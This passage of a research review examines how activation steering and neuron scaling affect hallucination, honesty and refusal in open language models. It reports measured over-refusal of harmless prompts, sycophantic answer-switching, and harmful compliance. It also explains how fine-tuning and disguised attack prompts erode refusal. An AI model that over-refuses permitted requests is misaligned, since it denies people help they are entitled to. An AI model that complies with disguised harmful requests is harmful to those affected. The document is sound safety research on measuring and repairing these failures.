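If hallucination and refusal depend on the same attention heads, training that suppresses hallucination could accidentally weaken refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues think this is why fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe. To prevent this, they keep the training from changing the features involved in refusal.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the attention heads. They then identified the features that mattered most when the model refused about 200 harmful requests, and those that mattered most for wrong answers to 500 commonsense questions. They discarded features that appeared on both lists. The remaining refusal features span a subspace, the set of all directions that combinations of them can produce. During fine-tuning, each training step has an update direction g, and the method deletes the part of it that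 lies in this subspace:

g' = g − (the part of g in the refusal subspace)

This is the projection operation from activation steering, applied to training updates instead of activations. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added harmful requests with harmful replies, equal to 10% of the data.

| Training data | Method | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongREJECT |
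|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Harmless | Ordinary LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmless | Refusal-protecting | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmful examples added | Ordinary LoRA | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Harmful examples added | Refusal-protecting | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Harmless data did little damage. When the data included harmful examples, the method prevented most of the damage but lowered accuracy by about two points. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with attack success on AdvBench falling from 14.0% to zero. In Llama 3 8B, protecting the refusal features worked better than protecting 100 random features per layer, with attack success on AdvBench of 4.0% compared with 40.0%. Part of the advantage over ordinary LoRA may come from extra data, since only the protected version used the 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.

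The remedy did not make the model much more truthful. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B scored 34.8% before fine-tuning, 33.2% after ordinary LoRA and 36.5% with protection. Mahmoud and colleagues did not combine the method with ITI, TruthX or their own truth vector, so we don't know whether it would preserve refusal under truth steering.

### Abstention that scores as truthfulness

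The opposite side effect appears on harmless factual questions. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several steering methods on TruthfulQA. Two judge models scored each free-form answer, one for truth and the other for informativeness. As in the original benchmark, the truth judge accepts "I have no comment" as true, so abstaining raises the truth score.

Wang and colleagues suspect that ITI encourages abstention because it uses a single averaged direction. True answers come in several kinds, including confident statements, careful hedges and refusals to comment. Steering towards their average may lead the model to give whichever kind it produces most readily, which for a chat model is often a stock refusal. The data used to compute the vector may also contribute. The reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions is "I have no comment", so the difference in means between true and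 false answers probably includes some abstention.

IDEEA instead chooses a direction to suit the input. For each selected attention head, it groups the activations from true answers into two to six clusters, and does the same for false answers. It then pairs each false cluster with one true cluster so that the resulting directions are as parallel as possible. As the model writes, IDEEA applies one of these directions based on the head's current activation. One version picks the direction best aligned with the activation, and another picks the direction of the nearest cluster. Both are meant to push the model towards truth while changing the content of its answer as little as possible.

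The table compares ITI with the first version of IDEEA, which had the higher average score. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Model | Truthful, unsteered | Truthful, ITI | Truthful, IDEEA | Informative, unsteered | Informative, ITI | Informative, IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.7 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 63.0 | 54.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
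| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 86.8 | 87.1 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 73.2 | 90.9 | 88.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.6 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 39.2 | 56.0 | 63.0 |

ITI made all six models more truthful, but its effect on informativeness varied. Informativeness fell in both Llama models and slightly in Mistral, stayed about the same in Qwen, and rose by about 17 points in both Gemma models. Steering towards truthfulness can therefore lead a model to abstain more, but does not always do so.

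IDEEA did best in Llama 2 7B, the model where ITI did worst. The combined score there was 56.7% without steering, 50.9% with ITI and 78.5% with IDEEA. With IDEEA, truthfulness fell slightly, so the whole gain came from answering more questions. Across the six models, IDEEA improved the combined score by an average of 34.2% relative to no steering, compared with 16.2% for ITI, but ITI scored higher than IDEEA in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

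Wang and colleagues also counted stock refusals, such as "I have no comment" or "as an AI". IDEEA cut them from 36.5% of answers to 8.1% in Llama 2 7B and from 13.4% to 7.1% in Qwen2.5 7B, but raised them from 4.1% to 7.3% in Mistral 7B. Even with IDEEA, Gemma 2 2B gave a stock refusal to 35.4% of the questions.

The figures for ITI don't quite fit the explanation. Wang and colleagues write that refusals rise under ITI in Llama 2 7B, but their table shows them falling from 36.5% to 30.6%, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. In Llama 3 8B with ITI, 27.6% of answers were uninformative but only 0.3% were stock refusals. ITI can evidently make a model evasive without making it use stock refusal phrases, so a count of those phrases would miss the evasion.

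Avoiding abstention also probably doesn't require a direction matched to the input. Contrastive activation addition, which adds the same vector every time, reduced stock refusals in Llama 2 7B to 15.4%. Spectral editing, which applies the same projections to every input, reduced them to 7.6% and gave the best combined score of any method in that model, 87.3%. The problem may lie more in how ITI builds and applies its vector than in fixed steering itself.

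### Multiple-choice gains and free-form losses

A small test of a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, points to a related problem. Nguyen's individual project, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, began with neuron scaling and then tried ITI, which raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by 6.3 points. On SimpleQA, where the model must write its own answer to a factual question, the steered model abstained, replacing wrong answers with remarks about its own uncertainty rather than with correct answers.

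Nguyen steered randomly chosen heads to check whether any disturbance would cause the same failure, and found that it was specific to the truth direction. Steering only the first three tokens of each answer reduced the hedging and kept 90% of the multiple-choice gain, but it didn't restore the lost accuracy. Nguyen concludes that the direction tracked uncertainty more than factual recall.

*Detection Is Not Enough*, a later summary of the same project, adds a test on 500 held-out questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.8. Of the 43 answers that went from right to wrong, 30 named the wrong person, place or thing, so abstention was not the main problem this time.

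In the original ITI experiments, LLaMA 7B's score on TriviaQA had improved by 1.5 points. Those experiments used a different model and also a different format, in which Li and colleagues only checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability than one plausible false answer. A vector can help a model choose between two given answers and still make it worse at producing an answer itself.

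### How both side effects can occur

Declining a harmful request and admitting ignorance are different behaviours, and a model may represent them along different directions. This could explain why a model steered towards truthfulness would comply with more harmful requests and also abstain on more factual questions. Suppose a truth vector has a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction and +0.2 with a direction for abstention. At strength 5, it moves activations one unit away from refusal and one unit towards abstention. No one has published both cosines for the same truth vector, so this is only a possible explanation.

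The studies also built their vectors differently. Mahmoud and colleagues trained theirs on wrong answers and then reversed it, so true answers such as "I have no comment" had no direct influence on it. ITI averages over true answers, including such replies. This could make abstention more likely with ITI, but it can't explain all the results, because ITI also increased harmful compliance.

The closest to a direct comparison is Llama 2 7B, which both studies steered with ITI. It complied with 26.0% of AdvBench requests in one study and gave uninformative answers to 45.1% of TruthfulQA questions in the other, up from 37.0%. Llama 3 8B also showed both effects. However, each research team fitted its own vectors and chose its own steering strengths, so the results for these models don't show that a single vector at a single strength has both effects.

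A fair test of a truth vector needs to measure truthfulness, informativeness and attack success at the same steering strength. An answer of "no comment" counts as true on TruthfulQA and as safe on AdvBench, so abstention would look like an improvement if informativeness weren't measured. Attack success is needed to detect harmful compliance, which the other two measures would miss.

### Steering for honesty

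Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered for honesty rather than truthfulness, on the view that a model which already holds the right answer only needs to report it. They spread the steering over many layers, with a strength that peaks in the middle of the model and tapers off on both sides:

α_l = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here, l is the layer, μ is the central layer and σ sets the width of the peak. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, layer 16 gets the full strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%.

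The method raised honesty in all seven open models on MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model a neutral question to learn its belief, then pressures it to say something else. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Steering a single layer was less reliable. It reduced honesty in two Qwen2.5 models, although it beat the layered method in Mistral 7B (40.7% against 32.9%).

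Góral and colleagues did not test whether the steered models still refused harmful requests or remained useful on ordinary ones. MASK doesn't measure either of these, although one of its categories asks the model to write disinformation, where declining would be appropriate. The published result is a single honesty score per model, so it is unclear how often the steered models told the truth under pressure and how often they declined to answer.

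## What does scaling individual neurons change?

A steering vector shifts the whole residual stream, and ITI shifts the outputs of dozens of attention heads. Neuron scaling can be a much smaller edit, because it changes only a few chosen neurons. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found small sets of neurons that predict hallucination. Scaling them also changed several other behaviours, including harmful compliance, so an edit aimed at hallucination can have side effects even when it changes few neurons.

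### How to find neurons linked to hallucination

Gao and colleagues sampled 10 answers from a model to each TriviaQA question and kept only the questions where all 10 were correct or all 10 were wrong, with no replies of "I don't know". This gave 1,000 questions of each kind. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that stated the answer, since a phrase like "The answer is" makes no factual claim.

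They next measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. Neuron j adds h_j × w_j to the residual stream, and its score, called CETT, is:

CETT_j = length of (h_j × w_j) / length of the layer's whole output

If a neuron's contribution has length 0.2 and the layer's output has length 10, the score is 0.02. A very active neuron can still score low if its output vector w_j is short.

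The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the answer words, and separately over the other words. They trained a classifier of the same form as ITI's probes, with one weight for each neuron. They labelled only the answer words in wrong answers as hallucination. They used correct answers and the surrounding words as negative examples so that the classifier would not pick neurons that respond to any factual claim or to ordinary grammar. Training penalised the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

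The table shows how often the classifiers correctly identified hallucinations. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about made-up medicines and other things that don't exist.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
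| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

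On TriviaQA, H-Neurons beat random neurons by 14 to 20 points. They did worse than random neurons only in Llama 3.1 8B on invented things. Random neurons also did surprisingly well in some cases, reaching 80.9% in Mistral 7B, so information about hallucination isn't confined to H-Neurons.

The same classifiers worked on the base models, which have not been instruction-tuned. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons arise in pretraining, when a model learns to continue text fluently whether or not the continuation is true.

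### Scaling and "over-compliance"

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 to see what these neurons do. Each neuron supplies only a tiny part of its layer's output, so tripling its activation roughly triples its CETT score. They ran all six models on four tests.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | A question built on a false assumption | Answering without correcting the assumption |
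| Misleading context (FaithEval) | A passage that contradicts the facts | Giving the passage's answer |
| Sycophancy | A user who doubts the model's correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |
| Harmful requests | 390 forbidden requests, each inside an attack prompt | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four benchmarks. The average slope was about 3.03 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. At those rates, raising the factor from 0 to 3 would increase compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. But some models became less compliant at intermediate factors on false premises and harmful requests, and sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes activations outside their normal range.

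They interpret H-Neurons as encoding over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user's request even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. A model that invents an answer, accepts a false premise or helps with a harmful request is giving the user what they asked for. If they are right, silencing H-Neurons should make a model both more truthful and more likely to refuse harmful requests. That would be a better result than Mahmoud and colleagues got with their truth vectors, which increased truthfulness but weakened refusal.

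Making a model less inclined to comply is likely to make it less useful on ordinary requests too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough to reduce hallucination while keeping a model useful. None of their four tests measures usefulness on ordinary requests, although later work on capability-preserving neuron steering includes a test of H-Neurons.

The experiment also leaves a gap in the argument about hallucination, because all four tests measure how a model responds to a misleading or harmful prompt, and none measures how often it gets plain factual questions wrong. Gao and colleagues did look at TriviaQA performance under suppression, but they used it to choose the strength of the L1 penalty, so it isn't independent evidence. They also don't report scaling random neurons, which would show whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect.

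### Do these neurons predict hallucination, cause it, or contain it?

A set of neurons might predict hallucination without causing it, or affect it without being the only set that does. The evidence for H-Neurons differs for each of these claims of prediction, causal effect and unique location.

The finding that individual neurons can predict hallucinations has held up best. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure, with small changes, on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For Gemma 3 4B, a classifier using nine neurons reached 0.811 on TriviaQA, and one using eight reached 0.974 on BioASQ.

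How far the prediction generalises depends on the task. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains, including law, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when they applied a classifier to another domain. Yet Cavus and colleagues' TriviaQA classifier scored 0.868 on BioASQ. Both datasets ask for short factual answers, whereas the six domains require very different kinds of work, and a wrong verdict on code isn't a hallucination in the usual sense.

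H-Neurons may predict hallucinations partly by tracking the length of the response. In an individual project on Gemma 3 4B, Nguyen found 38 H-Neurons that identified hallucinations with 76.5% accuracy on questions not used in training. But when the neurons were scored over the full response, 36 of the 38 tracked its length more closely than its truth, according to *Week 2*, a progress report on the project.

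The claim of unique location is much weaker. Of the 22 H-Neurons that Cavus and colleagues found in Gemma 3 4B across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. The L1 penalty makes this hard to avoid, because it doesn't favour either of two neurons with identical scores. If the classifier needs a total weight of 2 from such a pair, weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all make the same predictions and incur the same penalty, which depends only on the sum of the absolute weights. With real data, a little noise can decide which neuron the classifier selects.

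The selection was unstable. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifier on resampled data, the average overlap between two selections (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) was between 0.45 and 0.69. With an L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights and so spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons were among the top-ranked neurons.

Nguyen found the same weakness in the neuron with the largest weight, which looked central to hallucination. The classifier no longer used that neuron under a stricter penalty, and removing it lowered accuracy by only one point. With a looser penalty, the classifier used 219 neurons instead of 38 and did slightly better.

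Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested whether it matters which neurons are selected. In four models answering medical questions, carefully chosen neurons beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. In BioMistral 7B, 500 random neurons from the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe. The signal is spread so widely that almost any few hundred neurons contain it.

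### Evidence that the neurons cause hallucination

The causal evidence is mixed. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled H-Neurons in Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 200 new questions per domain. Silencing the neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and tripling their activations had no larger effect. They conclude that H-Neurons can help diagnose hallucination but are not a means of controlling it.

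Cavus and colleagues found that silencing nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 0.496 to 0.472. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so more than half of the drop could result from disturbing neurons in general. The researchers did not test general capability, and they note that a broader loss of ability could explain the result.

Neither replication quite tests the over-compliance account. If silencing H-Neurons makes a model more likely to admit ignorance, it should replace some false answers with abstentions. Cavus and colleagues scored abstentions as wrong, so this change could not have raised accuracy, and any abstentions on questions the model would have got right would have lowered it. Five of the six domains that Vaddi and Vaddi used have a fixed set of answers, which gives the model little opportunity to abstain. A better test would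 use open-ended questions and count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately.

Nguyen's project includes a random-neuron control, which Gao and colleagues did not describe. On FaithEval, silencing the 38 H-Neurons lowered compliance with misleading passages from about 66.0% to 64.2%, while tripling their activations raised it to 70.5%. Scaling eight random sets of 38 neurons left it at about 66%. Scaling the H-Neurons also made the model accept more false premises on FalseQA, while scaling random neurons did not. These effects are small but seem specific to the selected neurons.

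The average also doesn't show how few answers changed. At every scaling factor, the model followed the misleading passage on the same 600 of the 1,000 FaithEval questions and resisted it on another 262. Only the other 138 answers changed, and about a quarter of those moved towards resisting the passage. Scaling seems to change the answer when the model is already close to undecided, much as a small shift along a refusal direction matters most for requests that a model only just refuses.

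Features that predict hallucinations well may not be useful for steering, even within one model. Nguyen trained another classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder, and it detected hallucinations as well as the H-Neurons did, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.843. But steering with those features changed compliance on FaithEval by only 0.12 to 0.16 points per unit of scaling, compared with 2.09 for the H-Neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues likewise found no reliable way to reduce medical hallucinations by steering the neurons that best predicted them, across 16 combinations of model and dataset. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) presents a detector that reads a small set of neurons before the model starts its answer, but makes no causal claim about those neurons because it did not intervene on them.

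One study did reduce hallucination by suppressing neurons. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models to list academic references from memory and checked each one's author, title, year, venue and identifier. In Qwen2.5 32B, they identified separate neurons for each field. Amplifying these neurons produced more fabricated details, and suppressing them improved accuracy, while suppressing random neurons did not.

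The study may have succeeded because Chen and colleagues used a penalty that works better with correlated neurons, kept only neurons that the classifier selected consistently, and matched them to a very narrow task. A probe trained to detect errors in one field did little better than chance on the others, so a single set of "hallucination neurons" would probably have missed most of the signal.

### Neurons chosen for their effect on the answer

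H-Neurons come from a search for correlations. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, instead selected neurons by their estimated influence on the model's choice between a true and a false answer. Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation gradually from a baseline to its actual value and tracks how the probability of an answer responds:

Attribution = (actual activation − baseline activation) × average change in probability per unit of activation

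If an activation rises from 0 to 2 and each unit of increase adds 0.05 to the probability of the true answer, the attribution is 0.1. The researchers selected neurons that consistently favoured the true answer over the false one on TruthfulQA, from both the attention and feed-forward parts of the layers. The table gives accuracy before and after they silenced those neurons.

| Model | Neurons silenced | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
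|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% → 58.6% | 63.5% → 62.9% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% → 49.9% | 58.6% → 55.2% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% → 49.4% | 60.1% → 59.5% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% → 43.3% | 70.2% → 62.4% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% → 50.0% | 63.4% → 52.1% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% → 49.4% | 59.1% → 49.9% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

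Silencing 37 truth neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 19 points. In every model, silencing as many random neurons as truth neurons changed accuracy by less than one point, so truth neurons have a clear causal effect. The contrast with H-Neurons is probably due largely to Li and colleagues choosing neurons by their influence on the output, but they also tuned the selection threshold for each model, partly to avoid sets too small to have an effect.

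Whether the effect concerns truthfulness is less clear. Li and colleagues take the lower scores on TriviaQA and MMLU as evidence of a general truth mechanism, but a general loss of ability would also lower these scores. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on TruthfulQA barely changed, while accuracy on MMLU fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5 3B provides the best evidence for an effect specific to truthfulness, since its score fell noticeably only on TruthfulQA.

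Silencing neurons can show that a model needs them to tell true from false, but it doesn't show that amplifying them would make the model more truthful. Li and colleagues did not report results for amplification, nor did they test refusal or harmful compliance.

### How answer format and response length misled the graders

Nguyen's project also found that two apparent effects of scaling came largely from how the experiment scored responses. The first scoring error made the model look less compliant than it was. One version of the FaithEval prompt calls for the exact text of the answer, but the scoring program looked for an option letter. As the scaling factor rose, the model increasingly wrote only the text, and the number of answers the program couldn't read grew from 9 to 150 out of 1,000. The program counted these as failures to follow the passage, giving a compliance rate of 63.6% at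 a factor of 3. Matching the text to the options recovered 140 of these answers and raised the rate to 72.1%.

The other error affected the results for harmful requests, in the opposite direction. Nguyen gave the model 500 prompts from JailbreakBench and at first limited each response to 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had done. Raising the scaling factor from 0 to 3 increased the share of harmful responses by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 10.0). While labelling responses by hand, Nguyen noticed that many seemed to stop before reaching their main content. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the share rose from 30.4% to 33.4%, an increase of 3.0 points that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 7.2).

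The short limit created a false trend because scaling changed where the harmful content appeared in a response. When the H-Neurons were silenced, the model often wrote a long disclaimer before complying. Amplifying them shortened the disclaimers. If two responses contain the same harmful content, but it starts after 300 tokens of disclaimer in one and after 100 in the other, a grader given only the first 256 tokens will mark the first response safe and the second harmful, although the model complied both times.

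Scaling may still affect harmful compliance, since the longer test's interval includes the original estimate of 6.2 points. But a remaining bias probably inflates even the 3.0-point estimate. When Nguyen checked a sample by hand, most of the grader's mistakes were harmful responses it had labeled safe, and it agreed least with the human labels when the neurons were silenced and the disclaimers were longest. Gao and colleagues' results for harmful requests may contain the same error, but Nguyen reran only Gemma 3 4B, so the size of the error in the other five models is unknown.

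Yes-or-no grading also did not capture a change in how serious the harmful responses were. When Nguyen regraded the full-length responses for severity, the share in the most severe category rose from 3.8% to 14.0% as the scaling factor increased. The number of harmful responses rose mostly between factors of 0 (silenced) and 1 (normal), while severity rose only when the neurons were amplified above 1. Silencing H-Neurons would therefore improve safety less than the original slope implied, and amplifying them could do more damage than a count of harmful responses would show.

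The measured effect on harmful compliance also depends on the grader. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a later summary of the project, compares two graders on the same responses. With the first, the harmful share rose by 2.30 points per unit of scaling. With the second, it rose by 0.46 points, which was not significant, but substantive help with harmful requests rose by 2.00 points (interval 0.11 to 3.87). The graders disagreed most on borderline responses. The second grader has been used with only one random set of neurons as a control, so the evidence linking H-Neurons to severity is weaker than the evidence for the FaithEval result.

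Nguyen also checked whether H-Neurons affect safety because they overlap with the refusal direction. The neurons' combined effect on the residual stream did overlap with that direction, but almost all of the overlap came from layer 33, near the end of the model. The relationship largely disappeared without that layer, so the overlap can't fully explain why scaling these neurons makes harmful responses worse.

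## What does it cost to make a model refuse more, or less?

In most of the experiments so far, refusal changed as a by-product of steering something else. Developers also steer refusal on purpose. They raise it in models that help with harmful requests, at the risk of over-refusal, and lower it in models that refuse harmless ones, at the risk of harmful compliance.

### Making a model refuse more

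In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a plain refusal vector is active on every input. They used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from the FalseReject benchmark. They sorted replies to the harmless prompts into full answers, safe partial answers and refusals.

| Model | Vector | Full answers to harmless prompts | Full or partial answers to harmless prompts | Harmful compliance |
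|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 56.3% | 95.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal | 38.4% | 88.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OPIUM | 61.3% | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.7% | 56.6% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 39.0% | 51.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OPIUM | 41.0% | 54.1% | 20.3% |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the refusal vector cut harmful compliance by 18 points and full answers to harmless prompts by almost as much. Outright refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 7 points, so most of the loss came from full answers becoming partial ones, which a simple over-refusal rate would have missed.

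OPIUM computes a replacement vector designed to act like the refusal vector on harmful prompts and leave the model's behavior unchanged on harmless ones. In Qwen, it restored the full answers but kept only 5 of the 18 points of added safety. In Llama, its results were almost exactly halfway between those of no steering and those of the refusal vector on all three measures. The original vector at half strength might do equally well in Llama, so OPIUM would need to beat that baseline.

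At high strength, a refusal vector can make a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. In the main results of Joad and colleagues, a direction taken from safety refusals made Gemma 2 9B refuse all 100 harmful prompts and all 100 harmless ones. Across their 11 directions and three models, the steered models handled between 47.5% and 53.5% of prompts correctly, while a model that refused everything would score 50%. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the responses. A direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and one derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't one. The effect on ordinary requests would probably be smaller, since this test over-represents prompts that the models mishandle.

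The effect also varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares directions for refusing because the model doesn't know the answer with directions for refusing on safety grounds. Adding either one generally made models refuse more of the prompts they had accepted, most strongly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma. In Llama, both directions had this effect across prompt types, so a vector meant to encourage "I don't know" could also increase over-refusal. Refusal steering is even less predictable in models that reason before answering, because refusal can also depend on the chain of thought, as Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in one 8-billion-parameter model in *Beyond a Single Direction*.

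Over-refusal can be concentrated around the requests that the steering is meant to fix. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 cases in which an open model gave real help with a harmful request, and treats each case as a fault to repair. It pairs each request with 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours, five of which copy the structure of the request and five of which reuse its alarming words in a harmless context. A precise repair makes the model refuse the original request and its variants but still answer the neighbours. A repair that makes the model refuse everything scores 100% on the harmful prompts and 0% on the harmless ones.

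Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, including CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer, which try to limit steering to harmful inputs. Even methods that greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests could make the model severely over-refuse similar but harmless ones, while MMLU scores barely changed. Few MMLU questions resemble a harmful request, so a stable score is weak evidence that steering hasn't increased refusals of harmless requests.

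### Making a model refuse less

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied the opposite aim. They call steering specific if it changes only the intended behaviour, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same. When the aim is to reduce over-refusal, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
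- Robustness specificity means that those related behaviours also survive a change of conditions, such as an attack prompt.

For each kind, they subtract the unsteered model's score from the steered model's score, so a large negative number means damage.

Goyal and Daumé compared five methods for steering models to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The first was difference in means, and the second used the weights of a linear classifier as the steering direction. The third, a supervised steering vector, is trained to make the desired replies more likely, and the fourth, ReFT-r1, combines such training with a classifier. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, estimates separate directions for mistaken and justified refusals, then reduces the overlap between them.

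All five methods included some protection for justified refusals. Partial orthogonalisation has it by design, and for the other four the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. They also chose settings that kept compliance high on harmless lookalikes and low on harmful requests.

The table shows each model's score before steering and the range across the five methods afterwards. The lookalikes come from the PHTest benchmark and the harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A response counts as safe unless the classifier Llama Guard 2 labels it harmful. The last column uses 100 harmful requests combined with 25 attack prompts.

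| Model | Lookalikes answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with an attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 88–94% | 97% → 87–98% | 55% → 25–36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 88–94% | 88% → 85–93% | 60% → 42–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 84–100% | 95% → 87–96% | 92% → 77–84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72–81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44–50% |

Every method made every model answer more of the lookalikes. On harder prompts from OR-Bench, which the researchers had not used to build the vectors, 18 of the 20 combinations of model and method also improved. General abilities mostly held up, except that the supervised steering vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Safety on plain harmful requests never fell by more than 10 points and sometimes rose.

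Under attack, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations. The protective training examples did little to prevent this. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, difference in means lowered safety by 28 points with or without them.

Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods with the largest gains in helpfulness often had the largest losses under attack. However, some methods lose much more than others for the same gain. In Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT-r1 gained only 5 points on each set of lookalikes and lost 23 under attack, while partial orthogonalisation gained 9 points on PHTest and 57 on OR-Bench and lost 25 under attack.

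### Why attack prompts reveal the damage

To explain the losses, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations for different kinds of request along their two main axes of variation. Harmful requests disguised with an attack prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than undisguised harmful ones did. A vector that encourages compliance with harmless-looking requests would then also encourage compliance with disguised harmful ones. The protective examples can't prevent this if they contain only undisguised requests. The plot supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it shows only two dimensions and involves no intervention.

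Part of the difference may also come from the model's safety rate on each test before steering. As the earlier overlap calculation showed, a given shift in log-odds changes a probability near 100% much less than one near 50%. Llama 3.1 8B was safe on 97% of plain harmful requests and 55% of those with an attack prompt, which correspond to log-odds of about 3.5 and 0.2. Subtracting 1.3 from both gives 90% and 25%. The linear classifier's vector produced 87% and 25%, so a similar shift on both kinds of request could account for most of the result. This estimate is rough because it treats all the requests in each group as having the same starting probability.

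A uniform shift towards compliance can't explain the results for Gemma 2 2B. Its safety on plain harmful requests rose by 4 points with every method, while its safety under attack fell by 10 to 16 points. Steering must have affected disguised requests differently, as the plot suggests.

Testing a model only on requests it firmly refuses reveals little about those it only just refuses. Developers could also tune the steering on known attacks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not protect against new ones.

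### The same failure with misleading passages

Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered the same models to answer from a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The control test used questions without a passage. The robustness test paired questions with related but irrelevant passages, such as a sentence about the 1996 college basketball champions for a question about the 1994 champions.

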